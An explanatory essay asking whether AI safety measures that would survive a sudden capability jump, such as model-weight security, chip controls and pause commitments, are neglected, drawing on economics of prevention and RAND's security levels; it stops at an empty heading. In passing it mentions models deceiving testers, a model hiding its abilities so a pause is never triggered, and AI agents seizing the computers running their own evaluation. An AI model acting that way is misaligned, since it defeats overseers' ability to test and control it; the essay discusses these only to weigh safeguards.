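# Are AI safety measures built for a sudden capability jump neglected, and why?

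## What it means for a safety measure to survive a sudden jump

AI safety measures are the tests, training methods, security arrangements and rules that companies and governments use to try to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of them depend on assumptions about how AI progresses. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test it, fix what goes wrong and continue. But those fixes may not work on a new system that is far more capable than any the developers have tested.

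A few measures should hold up better in that case, including controls built into AI chips, promises made in advance to stop, and strong protection of model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A common claim is that such measures get too little money and attention because they are costly, slow to show results and hard to take credit for. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a jump and how it affects a safeguard.

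### Jumps and fast progress

From here on, a capability jump means a rise in ability from one AI system to the next that is so large and fast that developers don't have time to adjust the safeguards they tuned on the earlier system. Whether a rise counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how long people need to respond.

Writers on "take-off", the passage from present AI to much more powerful AI, mostly define a jump by comparison with a trend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls a take-off discontinuous when it runs much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted. By that standard, progress can be very quick without a jump. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of an early kind of image generator, which produced poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, although no single project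 was far better than its predecessors. How soon AI reaches human level is a separate question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even forecasts of human-level AI within a few years may be consistent with gradual progress afterwards.

*Continuity Assumptions* uses a drawing of two cliffs to show why the difference between a true jump and a very steep rise matters for safeguards. Only the steep rise has systems between bottom and top, such as models that try to deceive their testers and are bad at it. Developers can learn from those systems and slow down or halt. A commenter objected that an AI's climb from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours is technically continuous, but that this helps nobody. The essay's author replied that developers with a fast enough control loop could still stop partway. That seems right, but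 it makes their ability to stop depend on the loop's speed, which is why the definition above refers to safeguards and the time they take to adjust.

*takes on takeoff*, a short list of reasons to care about discontinuities, notes that smooth inputs can also produce abrupt abilities. Liu (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*, reports a possible case from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A measure of models' error in predicting text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and once it dropped below 0.8, models began to show breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The curve alone gives no reason to expect a change at 0.8.

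A rise in capability that looks gradual inside a company can look like a jump to everyone else. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some unreleased models are far more capable than those the public can use. The sources are employees and insiders, and outsiders cannot check their impressions, but if they are right, outside testers and regulators are tuning their safeguards on a model somewhat less capable than the one that is coming.

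### Model N and model N+1

In a hypothetical example, a developer has just finished a model, N, and wants to know whether it can break into computer networks. The developer runs a capability evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do, often of whether it has reached a dangerous level. N completes 20 of 100 tasks. The developer has set the threshold for danger at 50, so it concludes that N cannot do serious damage, trains N to refuse requests for help with hacking, and schedules the next round of tests. The next model it trains, N+1, completes 98 of the 100 tasks.

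The evaluation still partly works. If testers run it before anyone uses N+1, they learn that the model has crossed the danger line, but not by how much. The test has run out of hard tasks, so a score of 98 could come from a model that matches a good professional hacker or from one that is far better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers normally get warning time. They set an alarm some distance short of the danger line, measured in months or in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods), and prepare safeguards once the alarm goes off. N+1 passes the alarm and the danger line together, so developers lose that time.

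The trained-in refusals survive the jump less well. The developer can train N+1 on the same examples, but those cover the harmful requests that people thought of when N was the best model. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan suggested to Albanie, one of Shah's co-authors, that developers cannot have trained an AI to refuse a new way of doing harm if the AI finds it before they do. Albanie agreed, and said that developers have to keep scanning for new risks. The training may also be shallow even before the jump. Shah and colleagues cite research in which most of the effect of such training came from changing the first few word-pieces of a model's answer.

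New training needs someone to judge N+1's answers, and the judges may be people assisted by N. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often weaker overseers succeed against stronger systems in four games, using the Elo scale used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player can expect to score about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three. These percentages come from games and should not be applied to a real laboratory. But success fell further as the overseen system grew stronger, which is a concern for a developer whose best assistant is N.

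Security for the weights is different, because keeping them on isolated machines that few employees can reach presents a thief with the same barrier whether the model is weak or strong. That barrier matters more after the jump, since a thief who has the weights can easily remove the model's refusals with a little further training. RAND, an American research organisation, grades such security from SL1, for amateur attackers, to SL5, for top-priority operations by the most capable states. N+1 is a more attractive target than N, so the developer's security may be a level or two too low. Securing the weights also does not affect what paying customers do with the model through ordinary access.

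A rule enforced in a chip is a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a change to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that lets others verify or limit how the chips are used. For example, chips could be designed to stop working together in clusters above a licensed size. That rule doesn't depend on N+1's abilities, so it still applies after the jump. However, it would not have prevented the jump if N+1 came from a new method that needs fewer chips.

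The remaining measure is a binding precommitment, a promise made in advance to act, for example to pause, when a stated condition is met. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put a promise to pause into early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on which safeguards its models need as their abilities grow. Such a promise covers N+1 as well as N, and nobody has to understand N+1 to stop training it. But someone has to notice that the condition has been met. The developer also has to keep the promise when N+1 has become very valuable, so the promise is binding only if withdrawing it would hurt the developer.

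Locked-down weights, chip rules and promises to stop are jump-robust measures, meaning they keep much of their value after a capability jump. Evaluations and trained-in fixes are gradualist measures, meaning their value depends on capability rising slowly enough for people to observe, test and correct AI systems. The same distinction applies to law and policy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that if progress is discontinuous, arrangements set up beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than liability and market reactions, which come after the harm.

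### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

The paper by Shah and colleagues sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI. One of its five stated assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with the computation, research effort and data that go into them, with no large jumps relative to those inputs.

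The assumption made by Shah and colleagues deliberately leaves out calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a feedback loop, which would sharply increase research effort and, with it, capabilities. Their assumption would still hold, but there could be a capability jump in the sense used here if the loop left people too little time to adjust. They answer that AI systems must speed up the safety work as well.

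Filan pressed Albanie on how anyone could test and correct at such a pace. Albanie replied that developers would keep projecting their safety buffers forward and reassess at shorter and shorter intervals, with AI systems doing much of the work, and that if they could not reach enough confidence, "the system would have to stop". He added that stopping would follow from a failed risk assessment and is not a founding axiom of the plan. So at the fast end of the range, the approach relies on a willingness to halt that was stated in an interview, which falls short of a binding precommitment.

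Several of DeepMind's methods depend on capabilities improving without sudden jumps. Its researchers rely on repeated testing throughout and expect to discover their mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve. They extrapolate trends to decide what to prepare next, such as stronger sealed environments for running models, which should be ready before any model can copy its own weights out. They build buffers into their evaluation thresholds. They also put off addressing some risks altogether, including those from superintelligence, because they expect evidence to arrive before the danger does.

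Continuity matters perhaps most for what they call bootstrapping, in which AI systems that humans have already aligned (made to pursue the goals their developers intend) help to align their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, lay out the logic of such a plan. Agent N, together with human researchers, gathers the evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, then N+1 does the same for N+2, and the hope is that each gap is small enough for the necessary research to lie within the older agent's reach. A single large gap breaks the chain. (Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry that the chain could fail even with small gaps, through errors that nobody detects.)

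DeepMind's plan also includes security for model weights, which does not depend on continuity in the same way. But under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, evaluators first check whether a model has a dangerous capability, and the company adds security and deployment safeguards if it does. The timing of the security therefore still assumes gradual progress, even though the security itself could withstand a sudden jump.

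The assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are not too frequent, are confined to narrow skills, and are not so large that a model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. Shah and colleagues consider bigger surprises unlikely. They add that if this is wrong, less predictable progress would require wider safety margins, and in the extreme case adequate protection would become economically infeasible.

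### Robustness as a matter of degree

No measure survives a jump of unlimited size. The security around the weights depends on software, hardware and people, and N+1 may be very good at attacking all three. N+1 also starts inside the developer's systems. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their own evaluation. A developer that built its defences against foreign hackers may have done little to defend against an attacker that is already inside. Chip controls have the same weakness wherever they rely on software that a capable system could rewrite.

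Promises to stop can fail for a different reason. In the example, suppose the developer had promised to pause once a model completed 50 of the 100 tasks. That promise depends on the evaluation, so if the developer runs the test late, or N+1 hides what it can do, nothing triggers the pause. The developer could instead tie the promise to the amount of computation used in training. This would require no capability test, but it would sometimes halt harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with little computation.

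Gradualist measures can also become more robust. Testers can add tasks far harder than any current model can manage, or set the alarm to trigger much further below the dangerous level of capability. Both cost money and delay releases, but an evaluation with a very wide margin could still work after a moderate jump that defeats a badly guarded server. The two labels describe where a measure usually falls on a scale, and the design of a particular measure can move it quite far along that scale.

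### The claim, and what would count as neglect

The claim to be tested is that jump-robust measures are held back because they are expensive, take a long time to show results, and earn little credit. A chip control, for example, must be designed and manufactured, and then the old chips have to wear out. Measures that prevent theft earn little credit because there is no visible event to show that they worked.

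On the same account, gradualist work is attractive for three reasons. Its results are legible, meaning that an outsider can see them, measure them and attribute them to the people who produced them. It fits the length of a grant and the format of a journal article. It is also commercially useful to companies, since customers want tested models that behave predictably.

These explanations can lead to different predictions. A promise to stop costs a company almost nothing to write, and keeping it costs money only if the company has to forgo sales. If such promises turn out to be as rare as well-guarded model weights, research budgets cannot fully explain why both are rare.

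A safety measure is neglected if another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere, so a measure can get less money than others without being neglected. A promise to stop may need only a few lawyers and a board resolution, in which case a small budget would not be a sign of neglect. Securing model weights, on the other hand, could receive enormous sums and still be underfunded.

Whether another dollar does more good on a gradualist measure or a jump-robust one depends on the probability of a jump. Let *p* be that probability, *J* the good the dollar does if a jump comes, and *G* the good it does if none comes. The dollar's expected value is *pJ* + (1 − *p*)*G*. Suppose a gradualist measure has a *G* of 10 and a *J* of 0, while a jump-robust measure has a value of 4 in both cases. The gradualist dollar then has an expected value of 9 at *p* = 0.1, 4 at *p* = 0.6 and 3 at *p* = 0.7, so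 the jump-robust measure is the better use of the dollar only when *p* is above 0.6. In practice, *J* and *G* also fall as funding grows and the best projects fill up, so the size of a budget alone cannot show whether a measure is neglected.

There are four rival explanations for a gap in funding. Jumps may be unlikely. Work that assumes gradual progress may do more good per dollar at present. It may not yet be possible to spend more money well on measures that would survive a jump. And some of those measures may be a job for governments, which private funders can do little to replace.

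## Why prevention with invisible results is underfunded in other fields

Economists and political scientists studied the proposed causes of neglect long before anyone applied them to AI safety. Their evidence comes from schools, chemical plants, hurricanes and central banks, and it supports some parts of the claim much better than others.

### Credit for work that someone can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is teaching, where tests measure basic skills such as arithmetic fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking. Critics of paying teachers by test scores expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests miss.

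In the simplest version of the model, an hour spent on arithmetic tires the teacher as much as an hour spent on curiosity, and the teacher will willingly work, say, 40 hours a week for a flat salary. Neither duty earns extra pay, so the teacher will split the hours however the school asks. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, worth $5 for each hour spent on arithmetic, moving an hour from curiosity to arithmetic earns the teacher $5 and takes no extra effort. The teacher will therefore keep moving hours until curiosity gets none. The bonus may persuade the teacher to work 45 hours instead of 40, but all 45 will go to arithmetic.

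Whether flat pay is better depends on how much the employer needs the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is better in an extreme case, where the job is worthless without that work. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes a renovation on time, but cannot measure attention to detail. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to neglect detail entirely, which ruins the job. With a flat fee, the contractor is willing to put some effort into both speed and detail.

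In milder cases a bonus can make sense, but a smaller one than the measured work alone would justify. If the employer measures without error, and the worker does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, the best bonus per hour is *B*₁ − *kB*₂. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of another hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of hours the worker takes from unmeasured work for each hour added to measured work. With *B*₁ = 10, *B*₂ = 5 and *k* = 0.8, the best bonus is 6. If *B*₂ is 15 instead, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, *k* is negative and a bonus for one increases the hours spent on both.

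The evidence for the model is mostly that firms behave as it predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where independent franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. They argue that a bonus would lead those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure. These are comparisons between firms, not experiments, so other explanations are possible.

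As a remedy, the model suggests giving the measured work to one person and the unmeasured work to another, who gets a flat salary. In research, citations, press coverage and job offers work like the school's bonus, and a funder can't remove them by paying flat salaries. Researchers who can choose their topics may well drift away from work that earns no credit. But credit alone doesn't explain why a funder who wants the work done doesn't hire people to do only that work. The explanation also requires that the funder need visible results, perhaps to satisfy a board or donors.

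### Results that arrive after the funder has moved on

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder has a 30% chance each year of changing priorities, and that the staff who chose a project get credit only if the funder still cares about it when the result arrives. The chance of that after *t* years is 0.7 to the power *t*, which is about 84% for a result due in six months and 17% for one due in five years. The five-year project therefore has to be roughly five times as valuable to look equally attractive to the staff. If the funder's chance of changing priorities is 10% a year, the figures are 95% and 59%, and the five-year project needs to be only about 1.6 times as valuable.

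Ordinary impatience has a much weaker effect. At an interest rate of 4% a year, a benefit five years away keeps 82% of its value. A levee holds back water whether or not the official who paid for it is still in office. If a project will be finished anyway, the fall from 82% to 17% is therefore pure distortion. But a funder who changes priorities may cancel a half-built project. That loss is real, and a sensible funder should count it.

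Delay also does less harm if a project produces something visible along the way. A five-year programme that delivers a working prototype every six months can earn credit ten times. The projects that suffer most have nothing to show until the end, or never have anything to show.

### Firms that stop maintaining their machines

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examine why so many firms start improvement programmes and so few benefit. They drew on more than a dozen in-depth case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. The paper's title came from an engineer at a car company.

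A plant's output depends on how many hours people work and on how much each hour produces, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Maintenance and training raise capability after a delay, and without them it decays. Suppose output falls short of its target and managers push people to work harder. The workers first give up breaks and put in overtime, then skip maintenance when they run out of spare hours. Output rises at once, because machines that would have stood idle for servicing keep running. Months later the machines start to break down and output falls short again. The managers then push harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

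Managers rarely recognise the trap because the early results mislead them. In one of the article's examples, a plant needs six more hours of production per worker each week. The workers get two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training and maintenance. The managers see six extra hours, credit all six to their own strictness, and so overestimate its effect threefold. When equipment later breaks down, they conclude that the workers are slacking again. The firm also promotes people who rescue late projects, so senior management becomes dominated by people who are good in emergencies.

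An organization can have a large maintenance budget and still underfund prevention. Du Pont, the chemicals company, found in 1991 that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, although its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Much of its effort was going into repairs, which left too little for prevention. Similarly, a company could spend a lot on AI security overall but too little on prevention.

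Repenning and Sterman report seeing these dynamics in almost every organisation they studied, but case studies are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, which follows two improvement efforts at a single firm, they emphasise the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the reward. The effect of this delay is hard to separate from the effect of missing credit, because people get no credit for maintenance partly because its benefits come so long after the work.

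### Voters, disaster relief and preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) contains the best-known measurements of how the public rewards prevention. For each US county in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, Healy and Malhotra compared the vote share of the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness over the previous three years. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so their estimates are based on changes within a county from one election to the next.

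Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. They also estimate that a 1% rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over four years, gained the party some 4,500 votes, or one for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

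Yet preparedness seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced disaster damage by $7.37 within a single election cycle, and by about $15 in total when later years are included. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, whereas whether preparedness is neglected depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar would do less good if the government had already paid for the most urgent work. But even at a tenth of the $15 return, it would prevent more damage than it cost.

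Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters behave this way, and their results fit the usual explanation less well. If voters ignored preparedness because its benefits come after the president has left office, they should reward projects that start and finish within one term, but they did not. Voters also don't seem to simply forget, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more votes than small ones.

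Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not confidently tell whether voters ignore preparedness spending because it is preventive or because it is collective. They also had no measure of media coverage. Invisible results remain a plausible reason why voters ignore this spending, but the study does not establish it.

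Politicians may also be misjudging the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, and so fail to use public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right if voters favour preparedness when asked but don't notice who paid for it.

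The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the problem is worst when prevention succeeds completely. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox*, an extract from his 2025 paper on pandemics, he observes that the captain of the Titanic would have received little credit for avoiding the iceberg. He states the paradox as "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." When a critic of the paper cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare, Tabarrok replied that the predicted harm did not occur partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible.

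Tabarrok's full paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance*, 2025) attributes the poor response to COVID-19 to short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) cites his example of the US stockpile of protective equipment, which was severely inadequate when the pandemic came. Tabarrok doubts that better leaders would have done much better under the same incentives, so he recommends measures that can work despite those incentives, such as monitoring wastewater and developing vaccine libraries in advance.

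His account is persuasive, but it adds little independent evidence about voters, because he relies on Healy and Malhotra for the claim that politicians gain more from handling emergencies than from avoiding them. The Montreal Protocol is also an awkward example, because governments did sign it, whatever credit they received afterwards. And a false alarm looks much like a prevented disaster, so some of the precautions that earned no thanks will have been unnecessary.

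### Promises that are worth making and later worth breaking

A promise to stop can also fail because whoever made it may later prefer to break it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can announce the best possible plan and later have good reason to abandon it, even if it has learned nothing new and its goals haven't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency.

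Their example is a flood plain where, on balance, society would be better off if nobody built houses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the houses are worth 5 to their owners, levees to protect them would cost taxpayers 8, and flooding without levees would cost the owners 12. Compared with having no houses, houses with levees leave society 3 worse off, and houses without levees leave it 7 worse off. The government therefore promises never to build levees. If people believe the promise, they stay away. But once the houses exist, building levees is the better choice, because society then loses 3 instead of 7. People can see this in advance, so they build, and society ends up 3 worse off.

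The government goes wrong because it decides about levees again after the houses are built. By then the decision can no longer affect where people build, so the government ignores that effect, even though its promise was meant to produce it. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not to blame, since each decision takes the entire future into account. More far-sighted leaders would therefore not solve the problem. The remedy is to take away the later choice, for example with a law against building on the flood plain.

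Such remedies can work. Cancelling the patent on an existing invention would let everyone use it cheaply, but Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose this, because patents exist to encourage the next inventor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), traces the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s to this research. It judges that the reforms arguably helped bring low and stable inflation, though other things changed in those years too.

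A company's promise to pause is similar. It wins trust from regulators, employees and perhaps rivals while the dangerous model is still some way off. When the model arrives, the company already has any benefits of that trust, and keeping the promise means giving up sales. However, a company may also withdraw its promise because it has learned something new, for instance that its rivals will not stop. Kydland and Prescott's argument does not depend on new information, so a withdrawn promise, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, does not by itself prove time inconsistency.

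### Where prevention did pay

Some organisations do keep paying for prevention. Repenning and Sterman describe a refinery in Lima, Ohio, that British Petroleum had pushed into the capability trap by cutting costs in the 1980s. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced a training game, first developed at Du Pont, in which players run a plant and discover that better maintenance worsens results before improving them. Maintenance costs at Lima then rose by 30% in six months. The managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on.

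The average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. Pumps failed more than 640 times in 1991 and 131 times in 1998. The reported gains were $43 million a year, against costs of $320,000 a year. Those figures come from trade-conference papers and a personal communication, so they may be generous. Du Pont's figures allow a better comparison. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at its plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not assigned at random, but the difference is large.

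Prevention paid in these plants because its results were visible. When pumps fail hundreds of times a year, maintenance visibly lowers the count, and similar plants give some idea of what would have happened without it. The savings also went to the company that paid for the maintenance, within a few years. None of this holds for an event that may happen only once, such as the theft of a particular set of model weights. Even Du Pont struggled to keep its programme going. A member of the team predicted that managers would take people away once the problems declined, and company-wide job cuts did weaken the programme.

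Funding for protection against rare disasters has tended to come after a disaster that everyone saw. Healy and Malhotra cite California's Central Valley, where experts were calling the levees a time bomb in January 2005. Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. But concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although the narrower question accounts for some of the fall.

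Visible prevention can also receive too much money. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of September 2001 because voters can see it. If so, governments may overvalue or undervalue preventive measures depending on how easily people can picture the threat.

### What each cause predicts for AI safety

All of these causes could produce a gap between jump-robust and gradualist measures, but they should leave different traces.

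| Possible cause | What to expect if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Researchers who choose their own topics avoid work with no visible result, while salaried teams with no other duties still do it | The gap is just as wide where such teams exist |
| Delay | Chip controls do worst, because chips take years to design and replace. Measures that take months do better | Quick jump-robust measures are equally rare |
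| Capability trap | Companies cut preventive security work when a rival pulls ahead, and notice the damage much later | Preventive work holds steady during races to release models |
| Public attention | Government money follows a visible failure, goes mainly to failures of that kind, and then fades | Governments pay for protection before any incident, or keep paying long afterwards |
| Time inconsistency | Companies promise to pause while dangerous models are far off, then weaken the promise as they approach, unless an outsider can enforce it | Voluntary promises survive when keeping them is expensive |

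Promises to pause are especially useful for telling these causes apart, because a company can write one in weeks and gets credit the day it announces it. If lack of credit and delayed results were the only causes, such promises should be common and should last. Time inconsistency is a reason to expect companies to abandon their promises, but not a reason to expect them to make few in the first place.

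Spending after an incident can help test the rival view that funders have simply judged jumps unlikely. A break-in by AI agents makes the danger easy to picture, but it may provide little evidence about whether the next model will be far more capable than the last. If funding for jump-robust measures rises sharply after such an incident, the earlier shortage was probably due more to a lack of attention than to a considered estimate of *p*, the probability of a jump.

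## Protecting model weights against states

Model weight security is a useful first test of these explanations because specialists have described in some detail what it would require and made rough guesses at the cost. Companies also spend heavily on ordinary computer security, which is easy to confuse with protection against states.

### RAND's five levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill and, with the experts' help, estimated how likely each group was to succeed with each method. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it protects against.

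| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
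| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while chips are using them, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, secrecy rules as strict as those for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

SL4 adds states to the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. RAND counts eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals and employees but not for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. States can also attack more cheaply than outsiders tend to think. An unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

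Even governments have lost secrets they badly wanted to keep. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) gives the example of the American F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers got many of the plans by breaking into some of the less secure contractors and using that access to get into others.

Defenders have one advantage in the enormous size of the weights. A leading model takes up terabytes, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines makes theft very slow. Suppose a model occupies 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for more than 15,000 words of text a second, but a thief would need about 230 days to copy the weights. Such a limit does little to protect research secrets, though, which can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*. The experts who spoke to RAND also argued heatedly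 about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody enters the server room unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The obstacle was mostly engineering, because RAND had left out any measure that needed novel research. Some of the equipment did not exist yet, and companies had no way to serve customers from a model protected to that standard.

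All of this is expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some believed that SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, spending money on SL5 would do little more than delay such an operation.

### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's outline into something engineers can build. It started in March 2025 inside an American non-profit, and its technical work draws on about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for an AI company that is close to automating its own research,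 which is also when a feedback loop might produce a capability jump.

The draft asks for changes in four areas:

- **Facilities.** The machines that hold the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. They run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and anything too large for the slow outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted drives. The rooms follow American government rules for secret intelligence, with no wireless devices, interlocking double doors and, unless a safety code requires them, no windows. Because a state can read data from stray radio emissions, shielded racks must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.
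- **Hardware.** AI chips must decrypt the weights only inside the chip, deny access to the computer that hosts them, and resist physical tampering. Existing chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate general-purpose processor.
- **Staff.** Employees fall into five tiers. All of them fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Those in the top tier, who look after the weights, also go through interviews and accept close monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. Only they may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present.
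- **Supply chain.** Companies inspect a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, look into their suppliers' suppliers, and use more than one source where they can. They must also screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt a model, although nobody yet has a method that works against a sophisticated attacker.

Some of these requirements may be beyond any private company. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may be too weak against the attackers they have in mind, and that companies may need the government's help. But the government's usual methods don't fit the industry well. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that US clearances take too long, that a very large share of technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. Supply chains pose a similar problem. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center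 Security* recommends that governments identify the data-centre parts that now come from China and shift production to more trusted places, but Thiergart thinks there is no time to bring the supply chain home and that other controls will have to compensate.

The target date is 2028 or 2029, and the draft covers only the items that take years to put in place. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later chip. A building with shielded walls is also hard to build at short notice. Most ordinary controls are quicker to add, and Thiergart and colleagues leave them to later versions.

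The draft asks companies to prepare now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, while working as usual until then. The task force calls this "optionality". It would be much better than starting from nothing, but six months is still a long time if capability jumps. In the earlier example, a company that waited for the test results on model N+1 before switching to SL5 would keep a dangerous model behind weaker defences for up to half a year. As in Google DeepMind's plan, the timing of the defences would still depend on gradual progress. A company that took jumps seriously would have to switch early and pay for SL5 when it might not need it.

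### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks the government should pay for much of the preparation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year programme, coordinated from the White House, to work on software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. The Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using the same methods as a hostile state, and the companies would have to fix any weaknesses the agencies found.

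The most expensive part is a set of government-owned data centres built to SL5, which private partners would help to run. A feasibility study would come first, then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, then full-scale construction. Nevo estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He gives no total for the programme and no dates for the steps, so it's hard to say how much a government could usefully spend in the first year. The feasibility study and pilots would presumably cost far less than the full-scale facilities.

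He argues for public money partly because companies don't bear some of the harm. If a foreign power plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in the meantime. He also argues that creating the option of SL5 doesn't slow AI development, since nobody has to use the tools immediately. That is mostly right, although engineers working on secure chips and buildings can't work on something else at the same time.

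### Where companies stand

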